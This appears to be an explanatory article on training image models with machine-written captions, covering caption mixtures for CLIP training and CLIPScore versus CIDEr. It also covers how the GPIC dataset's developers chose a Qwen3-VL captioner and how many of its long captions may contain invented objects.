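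Fine-tuned captioners did better on the Flickr30K test, where the new model has to match images with descriptions people wrote. The best training caption depends on its purpose, as does the best alt text.

CLIPScore predicted ImageNet accuracy much better than CIDEr did. It ranked the five captioners in the same order as the table's accuracy column, except for one reversed pair of neighbours. These captions had at most 40 tokens, so this doesn't contradict CLIPScore's poor results on long descriptions. The test may also favour CLIPScore, since the models being trained were CLIP models too.

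The best mixture for ImageNet kept the web text for the 30% of images whose text CLIP rated most similar to the image. The other 70% received BLIP-2 captions, and images whose new captions fell below the same similarity threshold were left out. This mixture beat the best method that used only web texts by 2 points on ImageNet and by 4 points on average over 38 tests. For matching images with captions, replacing every web text with a BLIP-2 caption worked best. That model ranked the right match first 41.7% of the time, compared with 38.0% for the mixture and 13.2% for unfiltered web texts.

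The ImageNet gain from adding BLIP-2 captions shrank from 2.5 points with 400 million images to 1.2 points with 1.28 billion. The machine captions added new nouns and phrases more slowly than web texts did, so each further million improved the new model less. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that machine captions carry over the captioner's biases and that training on them can amplify these biases. They didn't count invented objects in the captions. Random errors probably do little harm among millions of examples, but if a captioner regularly adds a dining table when describing pictures of food, the next model can learn to do the same.

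### How GPIC's developers chose a captioner

In *GPIC*, Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) released 100 million freely licensed images with captions written by a small open VLM, mainly for training programs that generate pictures from text. They used four caption formats because people may ask for a picture in many ways: 1% of the captions are lists of keywords, 45% are short, 45% are medium and 9% are long.

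To choose the captioner, they built a test of 1,520 images with reference captions that people made by correcting VLM drafts. A language model compared each candidate's captions with these references and gave 0 to 2 points each for overall quality, counting, spatial relations, matching attributes to the right objects, and reading text. The candidates were four sizes of Qwen3-VL. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 1.68 for overall quality, against 1.73 for the largest, a 30-billion-parameter model. The 4-billion-parameter model had the best scores of the four for spatial relations (1.60) and attributes (1.55), and it wrote about 50 short or medium captions a second on one Nvidia H100 GPU. The whole collection took about 1,500 GPU-hours.

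This is a better basis for choosing than CIDEr on one-sentence captions, because the references cover three lengths and the judge compares facts rather than phrases. But a person correcting a draft may overlook an omission that they would have avoided by writing from scratch. References based on VLM drafts may also favour captions in a similar style.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues also chose the captioning model by caption quality and speed, without training an image generator on each candidate's captions to see which worked best. That test matters because Nguyen and colleagues found that the captioner that scored best against human references did not produce the best captions for training.

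The 9 million long captions are probably the least reliable. Wang and Lai found an invented object in 46% of the detailed descriptions by Qwen3-VL-8B, a model twice the size of the one used for GPIC. Those descriptions were longer than GPIC's long captions (one of which has about 135 words), so the rate in GPIC should be lower. Even at a quarter of that rate, about a million of the long captions would contain an invented object.
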